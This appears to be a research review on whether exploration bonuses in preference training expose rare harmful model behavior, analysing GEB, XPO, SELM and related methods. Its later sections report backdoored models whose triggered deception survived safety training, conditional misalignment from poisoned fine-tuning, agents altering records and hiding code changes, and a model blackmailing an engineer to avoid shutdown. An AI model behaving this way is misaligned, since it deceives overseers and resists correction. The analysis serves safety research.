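Pass@16 is good for detecting small changes in low success rates. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, it has a 15% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. Doubling the rate to 2% raises that chance to 28%, although a single attempt would still almost always fail. A higher pass@16 therefore doesn't mean the model has become reliable. Pass@16 could also rise because the model varies its attempts more, without learning any new way to solve the problem.

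The conclusion would be firmer if Li, Oh and Li had reported the variation between runs for this experiment and had trained on the 5,000 easier problems for comparison. Without that comparison, the larger gains could come from the mathematical subject matter or the exact labels instead of the rarity of good answers. The experiments of Tuyls and colleagues do not rule out these explanations either, since they also focus on tasks with checkable answers.

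Simulations can isolate the effect of rarity more cleanly. Li, Oh and Li set up 1,000 options and gave the best one a very low starting probability. Training used 320,000 samples, 64 in each of 5,000 updates. DPO never sampled the best option and settled on a worse one. All three versions of GEB found the best option and made it the most probable. The bonus clearly works as intended here, but each option had its own adjustable parameter, whereas a language model's responses share parameters.

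Mei and colleagues' simulation of VPO is a weaker test because it contains no rare options. They drew the reference scores of ten options at random between 0 and 1, so no option could start with a probability below 3.9%. Averaged over 50 runs, VPO had slightly higher regret than a method without optimism for the first 100 rounds and lower regret later. Passive sampling would have tried every option within a few dozen samples, so VPO's advantage can't have come from finding options that passive sampling would miss.

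### Whether the policies explored more

A higher win rate does not establish that a policy explored more, because the bonus might raise the win rate in other ways, as COPO's first-round lead suggests. When Li, Oh and Li computed the linear version of GEB's bonus on all responses, it beat the baseline on Mistral by 1.4 points. When they computed it only on rejected responses, the lead grew to 2.6 points. The extra push against rejected responses could improve a policy even if the policy never produced anything new.

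To show exploration, researchers have to measure which responses a policy samples. Li, Oh and Li computed the probability of each response sampled in the last round of training under the reference model. Policies trained with GEB gave improbable responses more often than the policy trained without it. This is the most direct evidence that a bonus shifts a real language model's sampling as intended. However, the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so a policy that merely wrote longer answers would produce the same shift.

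The bonus hardly made the wording more varied. Li, Oh and Li measured the share of word sequences in the sampled text that were distinct. For two-word sequences, it was 27.0% without the bonus and 26.9% to 27.4% with it. For four-word sequences, it was 84.2% without and 84.2% to 84.5% with. This measure can't detect a new idea expressed in common phrases, and because it pools the responses to all prompts, it is insensitive to variety among the responses to any one prompt. Still, the results don't suggest that the bonus led the model to produce a much wider range of responses.

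The bonus also did not make responses much less coherent. GPT-4 rated them from 0 (fully coherent) to 3 (complete nonsense), and the average was 1.24 without the bonus and between 1.08 and 1.32 with it. Li, Oh and Li conclude that GEB moves the policy into "moderately underrepresented yet still semantically meaningful regions". Because these scores are averages, a few responses could still have been very strange.

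Zhang and colleagues instead measured the rewards of SELM's samples. PairRM gave higher scores to later rounds and to runs with a larger bonus weight, but these scores measure quality, and a policy could raise them by repeating one good answer. SELM's samples also usually had higher implicit rewards than those of iterative DPO, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as active exploration. But the average implicit reward of a policy's own samples is β times its KL divergence from the reference model, which also grows when a policy concentrates on fewer answers. In the wine example, a policy that always recommended the cold soak would have a KL divergence of 0.36, compared with zero for the reference model, even though it had stopped giving the other three answers.

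After the first round, SELM gave higher implicit rewards than iterative DPO to both the preferred and the rejected responses in held-out UltraFeedback data. Both policies had the same reference model in that round, so SELM had made both kinds of response more probable than DPO had. Since UltraFeedback's responses come from a range of other models, this is indirect evidence that the bonus moved probability towards text the policy would not usually write.

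Bai and colleagues tracked COPO's estimate of novelty during training. With a high bonus weight, the policy collected novel responses in the first two rounds, and novelty fell in the third. With a low weight, novelty rose gradually. The estimate comes from the same coin-flipping network that the bonus uses, so these results confirm that training moved the policy toward its target, but not that the responses were new by an independent measure. Novelty and quality also did not rise together. The highest weight ended with a win rate of 34.8%, slightly below the middle weight's 35.5%. On Zephyr, responses grew longer in the last round while the length-controlled win rate fell, which fits Bai and colleagues' suspicion that the bonus can reward length.

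The published results for XPO report benchmark scores but do not measure how unusual its samples were. For VPO, Mei and colleagues inferred exploration from the shape of the training curve. In a separate summarization experiment, they labeled fresh responses continuously instead of in three large batches. VPO's win rate against the starting model fluctuated more than online DPO's, especially with the larger of two bonus weights, but VPO eventually overtook online DPO. Mei and colleagues conjecture that VPO was collecting responses from less explored areas, which delayed learning at first and improved it later. Noisier optimization could also produce these fluctuations.

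### Truthfulness, and the missing measurements of harm

The experiments on XPO, SELM and GEB did not measure harmlessness, toxicity or refusal, and the main results for VPO and COPO do not include these measures either. The rate of harmful behavior before and after training with these bonuses is therefore unknown. Li, Oh and Li acknowledge that RLHF could amplify harmful behaviors if misused, but their tests measured preference, mathematics, diversity and coherence.

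The closest available measure is TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. XPO's results are the most concerning: after three rounds, Xie and colleagues recorded a score of 59.7 with the bonus and 61.8 without it. That gap of 2.1 points had grown from 0.5 in the first round and 0.9 in the second. Both policies still scored well above the starting model's 53.4, so training with the bonus improved truthfulness, but by less than training without it. The final deficit is about as large as XPO's lead on AlpacaEval 2 and comes from the same single runs, so there is little reason to credit the bonus with the lead but dismiss the deficit.

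Other bonuses had almost no effect on TruthfulQA scores. SELM's final scores on Zephyr were 52.4 with the bonus and 52.5 without it, and on Llama both were 56.5. COPO scored 53.4 on Zephyr, 0.9 points above the baseline, and matched the baseline on Llama. The SELM and COPO experiments used TruthfulQA as a multiple-choice test, which measures whether a model can identify a true answer among a few options, not how often it produces a dangerous one.

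Win rates can't show whether a bonus makes rare harmful behavior more common, because even a large increase barely changes them. Suppose a bonus raised the share of harmful responses from one in 10,000 to one in 100, and that every harmful response lost a comparison that an ordinary response would have won half the time. About eight of the responses to AlpacaEval's 805 prompts would be harmful, but the win rate would fall by only about 0.5 points, well within the variation between seeds.

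Larger samples would make the same increase easy to detect. Drawing 64 responses per prompt, as Li, Oh and Li did, would yield 128,000 responses on a test set of 2,000 prompts. About 13 would be harmful at the lower rate and 1,280 at the higher one. Even a fairly inaccurate toxicity classifier could detect that difference if its false alarms were rare enough.

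## What finding a rare harmful behavior would require, and the limit set by prompts

A test of 2,000 prompts would count harmful answers to those prompts only, and people send language models far more prompts than any test contains. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that behavior nobody saw during development is likely to appear after release, because safety training makes bad responses rare without eliminating them. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a harmful response with a probability of one in a million, which appears about once a day at a million queries a day. An exploration bonus is meant to bring out responses that a policy would seldom give, but whether it could help find rare harmful behavior depends on why the behavior is rare.

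### Four kinds of rare harmful behavior

| Kind | Example | Why developers seldom see it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizable harm | Asked about a wine stain, a model recommends mixing bleach with ammonia once in 1,000 responses. | The response is improbable, although labelers would reject it. |
| Appealing harm | Asked how to preserve green beans in jars, a model occasionally gives a charming family recipe that needs only a pan of boiling water, which does not kill botulism spores. | The response is improbable, and labelers who do see it like it. |
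| Prompt-dependent harm | A model gives safe cleaning advice in conversation, but recommends the bleach mixture 60% of the time when the question is a row in a cleaning company's spreadsheet. | The response is common, but only on prompts that developers do not try. |
| Gradual harm | An assistant that keeps a shop's accounts rounds a few figures, later edits old entries to match, and finally reports that the books balance. | Each step looks acceptable, and the harm is visible only over the whole course of actions. |

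Gradual harm is not only hypothetical. In simulated workplaces, researchers at Anthropic found AI agents altering records and hiding a code change.

Recognizable harm is well documented. Angell and colleagues gave five safety-trained models 313 plainly worded harmful requests, such as one for help with an email that would trick people into revealing their banking details. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

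A second model judged which answers were harmful. With 10,000 samples per request, a false-alarm rate of just one in 10,000 would flag about 63% of the requests even if no answer were harmful. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge was more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's refusals, so most of the Llama result is probably real.

Recognizable and prompt-dependent harms differ in degree. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording of a request can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An answer might have a probability of one in 100,000 with one wording and one in 100 with another. Adding the second wording to the training prompts would then help find the answer as much as a bonus that made it 1,000 times more likely with the first.

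### Five premises

The argument that an exploration bonus would deal with rare harmful behavior needs all of these premises:

1. Training samples a prompt on which the behavior can occur.
2. On that prompt, the bonus pushes the policy towards the behavior.
3. The push is strong enough for the policy to produce the behavior during training.
4. The labeler judges the behavior correctly.
5. The resulting update suppresses the behavior generally, including in other wordings and on other prompts.

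The argument can fail at different points for different behaviors. The bean recipe answers an ordinary question, so training may well sample the prompt, but the labeler would reward the answer. The spreadsheet row may never be in the training set.

Seeing a behavior, measuring its rate and removing it are also separate tasks. To see it, developers need the first three premises to hold and some way to notice it among the samples. Removing it requires all five premises to hold, but nobody has to see the behavior. Because labeling is usually automatic, a policy could produce the bleach answer and the update could suppress it without anyone learning that it had occurred.

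Rare harmful behaviors are also hard to measure. If a test of n responses contains no harmful ones, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/n. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Ruling out a rate of one in a billion would take about three billion responses, all of them harmless.

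Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed by sampling from an altered model. They add a vector to the model's internal activations that makes harmful responses more likely. To correct for this, they weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. With this method, 500 samples can be enough to estimate a rate of around one in 10,000.

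A policy trained with an exploration bonus could in principle take the place of the altered model, because DPO training already computes the necessary weight. For a response y, it is

π_ref(y|x) / π(y|x) = exp( −implicit reward / β ).

Suppose the reference model gives the bleach answer 0.1% of the time, and training with a bonus raises that to 5%. If every wording of the answer has become more likely by the same factor, each bleach answer sampled from the trained model counts as 1/50 of a response. About 10 of 200 samples would be bleach answers, giving an estimate of 0.1% for the reference model, with a typical error of about a third of that value. Sampling the reference model directly would take about 10,500 responses to reach the same precision. Without this weighting, a developer would overestimate the reference model's rate fiftyfold. The method loses its advantage if training has made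 the harmful answer rarer. A bonus also does not target harmful responses as Angell and colleagues' vector does.

### Prompts outside the training set

In all the exploration methods described so far, the loss and the bonus are averages over a given set of prompts. If a model had separate parameters for each prompt, a prompt outside the set would contribute nothing to either average, so no increase in the bonus weight would change the model's responses to that prompt.

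A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so training also changes its responses to prompts outside the training set. But the policy never generates responses to those prompts during training, so there are no labels to show whether the changes are good or bad. A stronger bonus could make these changes larger without improving them.

Harm that depends on the prompt can be found without an exploration bonus once the prompt set includes a prompt that triggers it. If the set included the spreadsheet row, at least one of two ordinary samples would contain the bleach mixture 84% of the time.

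The size of a prompt set limits which types of prompt it is likely to contain. If UltraFeedback's 61,000 prompts were a random sample of what users ask, they would almost certainly include a type that makes up one in 10,000 queries. The chance would be 46% for a type that makes up one in 100,000, and 6% for one in a million. Running more rounds on the same prompts or drawing more responses to each does not improve these odds. UltraFeedback is also not a random sample of current use. Its prompts are single-turn requests, so it cannot include the hundredth step of a bookkeeping task.

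Some methods do choose prompts. In AERO, each reward model in the ensemble votes for the response it scores highest. A prompt's disagreement score is zero if all the models agree and 0.69 if they split evenly between two responses. For each batch, AERO finds the cutoff that best separates high scores from low ones and sends the high-scoring prompts to the main labeler.

This gets better results from fewer labels. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, AERO reached a length-controlled win rate of 15.3% on AlpacaEval 2 after 31,500 labels from the main labeler, while online DPO reached 12.9% after 64,000. Singhal and colleagues also tried labeling the same share of prompts chosen at random, which did worse in all three paired runs with a Llama model. But every prompt in these experiments came from UltraFeedback, and AERO can only select which of those prompts to label, not write new ones.

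*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) had already argued that a learner should choose prompts as well as responses. Singhal and colleagues cite its theoretical result that, under a practical labeling budget, choosing prompts uniformly at random can leave the policy worse than the best attainable policy by a constant amount. Choosing prompts well is therefore valuable, but this method also selects from a finite set, so it does not make the first premise true for a prompt outside that set.

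### Forecasting failures on prompts nobody has tried

Developers can sometimes estimate how likely the worst untried prompts are to elicit a harmful behavior. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a prompt's elicitation probability, p, as the chance that one sampled response to it shows a given behavior. They measure p for a few hundred prompts and convert each value to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. For many distributions, the highest score in a set of n prompts grows roughly linearly with log n. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger sets.

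Along such a line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by the same factor. In this invented example, the factor is two thirds:

| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |

A developer who sampled one response to each of the first 1,000 prompts would almost certainly not see the behavior. But the forecast suggests that the worst of 100,000 prompts would produce it in about one of every 60 responses.

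Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among up to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

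These forecasts help with measurement, but they do not identify the dangerous prompt or remove the behavior. A developer must also specify the behavior in advance. The method assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, so, like a fixed training set, it can miss behaviors that appear only on prompts it doesn't cover. If a model recommends the bleach mixture on one prompt in a million and practically never on the rest, the ten highest scores among 1,000 prompts will probably contain no sign of it.

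Prompts from real conversations come closer to the right distribution. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe a method that OpenAI tested on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. The method takes the beginning of a past conversation, has an unreleased model write the next response, and checks that response for misbehavior. In a retrospective test, it would have exposed a new fault in GPT-5.1 before release, in which the model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecast rate of the same fault was 1.7 per 100,000 responses, while the actual rate was 35.2.

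The same technique could let preference training reach some gradual harms. A developer could use the first 99 steps of the bookkeeping task as a prompt and sample the hundredth. But the 99 steps would have to include the earlier small alterations, and the labeler would have to recognize the problem from the final step and its history. Williams and colleagues sample only one new response per conversation, so their method does not show how a new model's own choices build on one another. It also cannot reveal failures on conversations outside the sample. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

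### Behavior that waits for a trigger

In the best-known demonstration of prompt-dependent harm, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to behave deceptively when a particular trigger was present and normally otherwise. They then applied further training on good examples, RLHF, and adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke the bad behavior. According to the summary in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), the behavior persisted through all three, and adversarial training taught the models to conceal it better. Because the researchers trained the behavior in deliberately, the experiment does not show that ordinary training would create such a behavior.

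Later work showed that similar behavior can arise without a planted trigger. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o only on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and included a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful answers to standard questions, such as what to do when bored on a road trip. When the question mentioned a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of its answers were harmful.

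A second experiment mixed examples of insecure computer code with ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions, but the rate rose to 22.3% when a system prompt told it to format its answers as a Python string. Ordinary prompts rarely produced the behavior, so a labeler working with preference data that lacked such formatting instructions would have seen almost no misaligned answers to correct.

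### Searching for prompts instead of responses

Automated red-teaming addresses the missing prompts directly, by training one model to write prompts that make another model fail. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024), the prompt writer earns a reward when the target's response is toxic, plus a bonus when the prompt differs in wording and meaning from its earlier ones. The search therefore aims for failures, whereas preference training rewards responses that labelers like. A prompt writer with 137 million parameters found 196 prompts that led a Llama 2 chat model to give responses classified as toxic, although that chat model had scored 0% for toxicity on a fixed set of prompts. Some of these successes were classifier errors, including a harmless but confused reply that college football is not a valid sport. More recently, *Eliciting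 Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* describes models trained to find varied prompts that produce a specified behavior. Very rare behaviors remain difficult to find because the prompt writer almost never earns a reward. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk on this research, describes a partial solution that uses samples from a separate model to calculate a smoother reward. Jones and colleagues warn that even a successful search may find failures too rare to matter in practice and miss others by searching the wrong kinds of prompts.

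### Whether lessons carry over to unseen prompts

The best counterargument is that training on a limited set of prompts already changes behavior on very different ones. RLHF depends on this, since users rarely repeat a training prompt word for word. If a labeler rejects the bleach mixture for a wine stain, the update may also make the model less likely to suggest it for a blocked drain or include it in the cleaning company's spreadsheet. On this view, an exploration bonus only has to expose enough bad responses on ordinary prompts for the model to learn what is wrong with them.

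There is good evidence for this kind of transfer. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. Under the Python formatting instruction, this model gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, compared with 25% for a model trained on a single mixture with 90% insecure code. The later conversations therefore probably removed most of the behavior on a type of prompt they did not contain. The remaining rate was still ten times the rate on standard questions. With eight questions, 100 answers to each and three training runs, that is only about ten misaligned answers against one, but Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern in DeepSeek-V3.1.

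*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on both sides from Anthropic's models. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. That had been enough for chat, but when the model acted as an agent in fictional dilemmas, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The paper attributes this largely to the gap in the training data.

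They then compared ways of closing the gap in Claude Sonnet 4:

- About 10,000 examples of good behavior in dilemmas much like the test reduced the rate of misbehavior from 22% to 15%. Selecting the examples with the preference model used for RLHF worked even less well.
- Similar examples in which the model also reasoned about its values reduced the rate to about 3%, and to about 1% with a larger data set.
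- A data set about one twenty-eighth the size of that larger one, in which the model only advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, also reduced it to about 1%.

The effect of training on the advice data transferred from chat to autonomous action, as the reply requires. This training also did better on a broader set of alignment tests than training on near-copies of the dilemmas. But the result depended on carefully rewritten explanations, and without the final rewriting step the rate was 19%. A preference label contains much less information than such an explanation, because the model has to infer the reason for the preference.

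Models can also learn different things from the same data. In a small experiment at Anthropic, models were first trained on different descriptions of their intended values, then fine-tuned on identical data about cheese preferences. Each then expressed values on unrelated subjects that matched its own description. Likewise, one model trained on labels against the bleach mixture might learn to avoid toxic gas, while another might learn only to avoid those two words in answers about laundry.

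None of these experiments used an exploration bonus, so they show that transfer is possible but not that a bonus improves it. A bonus could help if prompt-dependent harmful behavior also appears at a very low rate in responses to ordinary prompts. The poisoned-recipe model gave no harmful answers to eight standard questions, each asked 100 times, which rules out only rates above about 0.4%. The model trained on insecure code and then on ordinary conversations still gave roughly one misaligned answer in 2,400 to standard questions. If prompt-dependent behaviors commonly appear on ordinary prompts in this way, training would not need the trigger prompt. A bonus could make the harmful response more likely on a prompt already in the set, and a preference label against that response might weaken the behavior where the trigger is present. This would work only if the bonus raised the probability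 of that response in particular, among a vast number of equally improbable ones.

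## Which improbable responses a bonus favors, and by how much

Most improbable responses are gibberish or harmless, so whether a bonus exposes a harmful one depends on which improbable responses it favors. It must also raise the harmful response's probability enough for the policy to produce it during training.

### Optimism and novelty favor different responses

Suppose a user asks, "My grandmother canned green beans in a pan of boiling water. Is that safe?" The table lists four possible responses, with invented values for the estimated reward and for the uncertainty of that estimate:

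| Response | Estimated reward | Uncertainty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary good answer: use a pressure canner | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Overt harm of a familiar kind: a stream of abuse | −3 | 0.2 | −2.8 |
| Overt harm of an unfamiliar kind: top up the jars with antifreeze | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Flattering falsehood: your grandmother was right, and you clearly have her instincts | 0.8 | 1 | 1.8 |

An optimistic policy adds the uncertainty to the estimate, so it picks the falsehood. It doesn't pick either of the overtly harmful responses, because even their optimistic estimates are far below that of the ordinary answer. A rule based on novelty alone would rank the falsehood and the antifreeze answer equally, since labelers have seen few responses like either one.

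The falsehood overtakes the ordinary answer once the policy adds more than a quarter of the uncertainty to each estimate. The antifreeze answer overtakes the ordinary answer only if the policy adds more than 3.75 times the uncertainty. Giving the uncertainty more weight never moves the antifreeze answer above the falsehood, because the two are equally uncertain and the falsehood has a higher estimate.

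An optimistic bonus therefore does little to expose harmful responses that labelers would recognize and reject. That is reasonable in a training method, but it makes the bonus a poor tool for finding such responses. The bonus instead pushes the policy towards harmful responses that labelers like, which their labels are least likely to correct.

Most novelty bonuses don't avoid this problem, because training combines them with a reward estimate, so a low reward still counts against the antifreeze answer. The selection method of Tuyls and colleagues is an exception because it ignores reward. It would send the antifreeze answer to a labeler as readily as the falsehood if both were in the sampled pool.

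### When the reward estimate is poor

The low estimate for the antifreeze answer must be based on some evidence, such as labels on other dangerous advice. If the preference data contain few harmful responses, the estimate may be badly wrong, and the consequences depend on whether the estimated uncertainty is high enough to reflect that.

Suppose first that the estimate is still −2 but the uncertainty is 4. The sum is now 2, the highest of the four, so an optimistic policy tries the antifreeze answer, and a competent labeler rejects it. The bonus exposes this recognizable harm because the reward estimate is so uncertain.

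Now suppose the reward model is confidently wrong and gives the antifreeze answer an estimate of 2 with an uncertainty of 0.2. The policy would move towards this answer even without a bonus. If the same reward model also supplies the labels, as in many published experiments, the labels will confirm the mistake, whereas an independent labeler could correct it.

SELM, VPO and XPO have no separate reward model. They use the policy's implicit rewards, which measure how far each response's probability has moved from its probability under the reference model, so every response starts training with a reward of zero. Earlier safety training may have made the antifreeze answer very improbable under the reference model, but this doesn't lower its implicit reward. Until labels on related responses lower that reward, these methods' estimates don't distinguish the antifreeze answer from equally rare good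 advice.

### The bonus that exact optimization would need

Exact optimization gives each response a weight equal to its reference probability times exp(reward/β). Adding a bonus b to the reward of a group of responses multiplies all their weights by exp(b/β) and leaves the other weights alone. The group's odds, its probability divided by the probability of everything else, therefore grow by the same factor:

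new odds = old odds · exp( b / β ).

Solving for b gives the bonus that would raise a group of responses to a probability of 1%:

| Probability without the bonus | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 4.6 |
| One in a million | 0.09 | 0.92 | 9.2 |
| One in a billion | 0.16 | 1.6 | 16 |

At β = 0.1, a bonus of 0.92 makes a one-in-a-million behavior appear in one response out of 100. A one-in-a-billion behavior needs a bonus of 1.6 to reach the same rate. The first bonus is modest, since a Bradley-Terry labeler comparing two responses whose rewards differ by 0.92 prefers the better one only 72% of the time. The KL penalty is also small, about 0.008 in units of reward, because the policy still gives its usual answers 99% of the time. So the penalty alone does not keep such rare behaviors out of reach.

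The probabilities in the first column already include the effect of the estimated reward. Suppose the reference model gives the antifreeze answer and the falsehood one time in a million each and almost always gives the ordinary answer. With the values in the four-response table and β = 0.1, the falsehood's sum is 0.6 higher than the ordinary answer's, which multiplies its odds by about 400, to one in 2,500. The antifreeze answer's sum is 2.2 lower than the ordinary answer's, which reduces its probability to about 3 in 10¹⁶. Because its estimate is 3 lower, its uncertainty would have to be about 3.9 higher than the ordinary answer's to raise its probability to 1%.

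The calculation also assumes that only the harmful responses receive the bonus. A bonus for every unfamiliar response raises the harmful ones much less. Suppose unfamiliar responses make up 10% of the policy's output, and one in a million responses is harmful. If all unfamiliar responses receive the same bonus of 0.92, they grow to 99.9% of the output, but the harmful ones reach only one in 100,000. A larger bonus would hardly help, because the policy has almost no familiar responses left to replace. To raise the harmful responses to 1%, the bonus would have to apply to a group that made up no more than about one in 10,000 of the original responses.

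### Why training may fall short of the optimum

Training reaches the optimum, if at all, through many small updates, and each update starts from a batch of sampled responses. A simple model shows what happens to a response that the batch omits. Give each response y its own adjustable score, or logit, θ(y), and let its probability be

π(y) = exp( θ(y) ) / (sum of exp(θ) over all responses).

If yᵢ is a response in the batch and z is a different response, raising z's logit slightly lowers the log-probability of yᵢ, at a rate of π(z). The chain rule then gives the slope of the whole loss L with respect to z's logit:

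∂L/∂θ(z) = −π(z) · Σᵢ ∂L/∂log π(yᵢ).

The sum of the slopes depends only on the responses in the batch, so the push on the missing response z is proportional to its current probability π(z). For the DPO loss, the push is zero because the slopes for the preferred and rejected responses cancel. For a bonus that lowers the average log-probability of the sampled responses, the slopes sum to the bonus weight, so each update raises z's logit by the learning rate times the bonus weight times π(z).

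Even if the learning rate and the bonus weight were both 1, a one-in-a-million response would gain only 0.000001 in the first update. The gain grows as the response becomes more common, and its inverse probability, 1/π(z), falls by about one per update as long as the batch otherwise matches the policy. Going from one in a million to one in 100 would therefore take about a million updates. XPO used about 5,000 updates with a bonus, judging by the batch size, prompt sets and number of passes that Xie and colleagues report.

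Other versions of the bonus have the same weakness. In the wine-stain example, the simplest GEB bonus pushed up the bleach answer's logit with a strength of 0.0006 when the answer's probability was 0.1%. At a probability of one in a million, the strength would be 0.0000006.

A missing response can also gain probability when training pushes the common responses down, because probabilities must sum to one. But the freed probability goes to all the remaining responses in proportion to their current probabilities. If training eliminated responses that made up 90% of the output, every other response would become ten times as common. A one-in-a-million response would reach 1% only after training had eliminated 99.99% of the original output.

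This may explain why GEB found the rare best option in the 1,000-option simulation in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, where the options shared no parameters. Training drew an average of 320 samples per option, so the policy could try the common options, learn how good they were, and shift probability away from them. Language has far too many possible responses for a policy to work through the common ones this way. The optimizer also matters. Adam, for example, rescales each parameter's step by the size of its recent gradients, so a tiny but consistent gradient can produce a step of ordinary size.

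### What shared parameters change

In a real language model, the same weights produce every response. A small update changes the log-probability of an unsampled response z by approximately

−(learning rate) · Σᵢ ∂L/∂log π(yᵢ) · ⟨ ∇log π(yᵢ), ∇log π(z) ⟩,

where the angle brackets measure how similarly the two log-probabilities depend on the model's weights. The probability of z no longer appears as a factor. A one-in-a-million response can gain or lose as much, proportionally, as a common one. SELM's effect on held-out responses that its policy had not sampled suggests that this happens in practice.

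Whether another response becomes more or less likely depends on how similar it is to the one being trained on. Lowering the probability of a careful answer about pressure canners tends to lower the probability of similar answers, including harmful ones that share most of its wording. It may raise the probability of answers that depend on the weights in the opposite way. Some of those could be harmful, but the bonus does not favor them for being harmful. Because responses share parameters, a rare response's probability could change by more than a little, but sharing parameters is not a reason to expect it to rise.

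How a response's rarity is spread over its tokens also matters. A one-in-a-million response may contain a single token that the model almost never chooses, or six tokens that each have a probability of one in ten. In the second case, batches will regularly contain responses that begin the same way, so labels and updates can act on the early tokens long before the policy produces the whole response.

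### How strong the bonuses are in practice

The published experiments used weak bonuses. Li, Oh and Li found that GEB's performance remained stable when the bonus term was between one millionth and one hundredth the size of the main loss. Larger bonuses interfered with learning from the labels, and with smaller ones the results reverted to those of training without a bonus.

For XPO, Xie and colleagues set β to 0.1 and used bonus weights of 0.00001 in the first round, 0.000005 in the second and zero in the third. At the start of training, a preference label affects a response's log-probability with a strength of 0.05 (half of β), which is 5,000 times the strength of the first-round bonus.

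These weights are not the b in the odds formula. If no label or other constraint opposes the bonus, even a very small weight would eventually move a lot of probability, so the weight mainly determines how quickly the policy moves. That speed matters a great deal when training lasts a few thousand updates at a small learning rate.

Measured gains in finding rare correct answers give a rough idea of what a bonus can achieve. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, a model that Tuyls and colleagues trained with their novelty bonus did as well with 80 attempts per problem as a model trained without it did with 256. Across three sets of mathematics problems, their method needed 3 to 13 times fewer attempts than standard training to reach the same success rate. These gains are far smaller than the 10,000-fold increase in the odds calculation. A checker that rewarded correct answers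 also contributed to them, whereas a recognizably harmful answer would get no such reward.

### How many samples it takes to see a rare response

If the policy gives a behavior with probability p per response, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent responses is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a one-in-a-million behavior, a 95% chance requires about three million responses. The XPO experiment used three sets of 20,000 prompts with two responses to each, or 120,000 responses. The chance that these would include such a behavior is 11%, even if the behavior could occur on every prompt.

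A bonus could change this without raising the probability to 1%. The first 40,000 responses came from the starting model, so the bonus could affect only the remaining 80,000. To bring the overall chance to 95%, it would have to make the behavior about 37 times as common in those later responses. Under exact optimization at β = 0.1, this would require b to be about 0.36.

A tenfold increase, which is within the range of gains that Tuyls and colleagues measured, would raise the chance to about 57%. For a behavior with a probability of one in a billion, the same increase would leave the chance below 0.1%. Bonuses of realistic strength could therefore matter for behaviors that ordinary training narrowly misses, if the bonuses favor those behaviors, but they would hardly affect much rarer ones.

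Methods that choose among sampled candidates face the same limit. If a method like AERO drew 20 candidates for each of UltraFeedback's 61,000 prompts, it would generate 1.22 million responses, with a 70% chance that at least one showed a one-in-a-million behavior. The improvement would come from generating more text, and the selection rule would still have to pick that response out of the 20 candidates for its prompt.

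### The reference model limits efficient search

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) proves that there are limits to what any algorithm can achieve, so a better algorithm may not avoid this arithmetic. The limits concern the number of responses that the algorithm samples from a model, which the paper counts separately from the number that receive a reward judgment. Deliberate exploration can greatly reduce the number judged.

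The relevant quantity is the coverage coefficient, which is concentrability for the optimal policy alone. This coefficient is about a million if the optimal policy almost always gives a response that the reference model gives one time in a million.

Their first theorem considers policies that apply adjustable weights to a fixed list of response features. In the worst case, an algorithm must either obtain judgments on at least an eighth of all possible responses or sample a number of responses that grows with the smallest of three quantities: the coverage coefficient, exp(1/(2β)) when rewards are between 0 and 1, and a quantity that grows exponentially with the number of features. The theorem holds even if the algorithm may sample from any of these policies, not just from the reference model.

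In the proof, only one of many responses is good. A policy is unlikely to produce it unless the policy's weights already point almost exactly in the right direction. The algorithm can search an exponentially large number of directions, or it can sample from the reference model until the response appears.

As with Proposition 2.1, the strength of the bound depends on β. At β = 0.1, exp(1/(2β)) is only about 148, so the theorem rules out very little. At β = 0.02, with at least 125,000 features, the coverage coefficient is the smallest of the three quantities for a one-in-a-million response, so the algorithm needs on the order of a million samples.

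Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that saves judgments while still paying the cost in samples:

1. Draw many pairs of responses from the reference model, but request judgments only on pairs whose features differ in a direction that earlier pairs have not covered. The number of judgments stays bounded however many pairs the algorithm draws.
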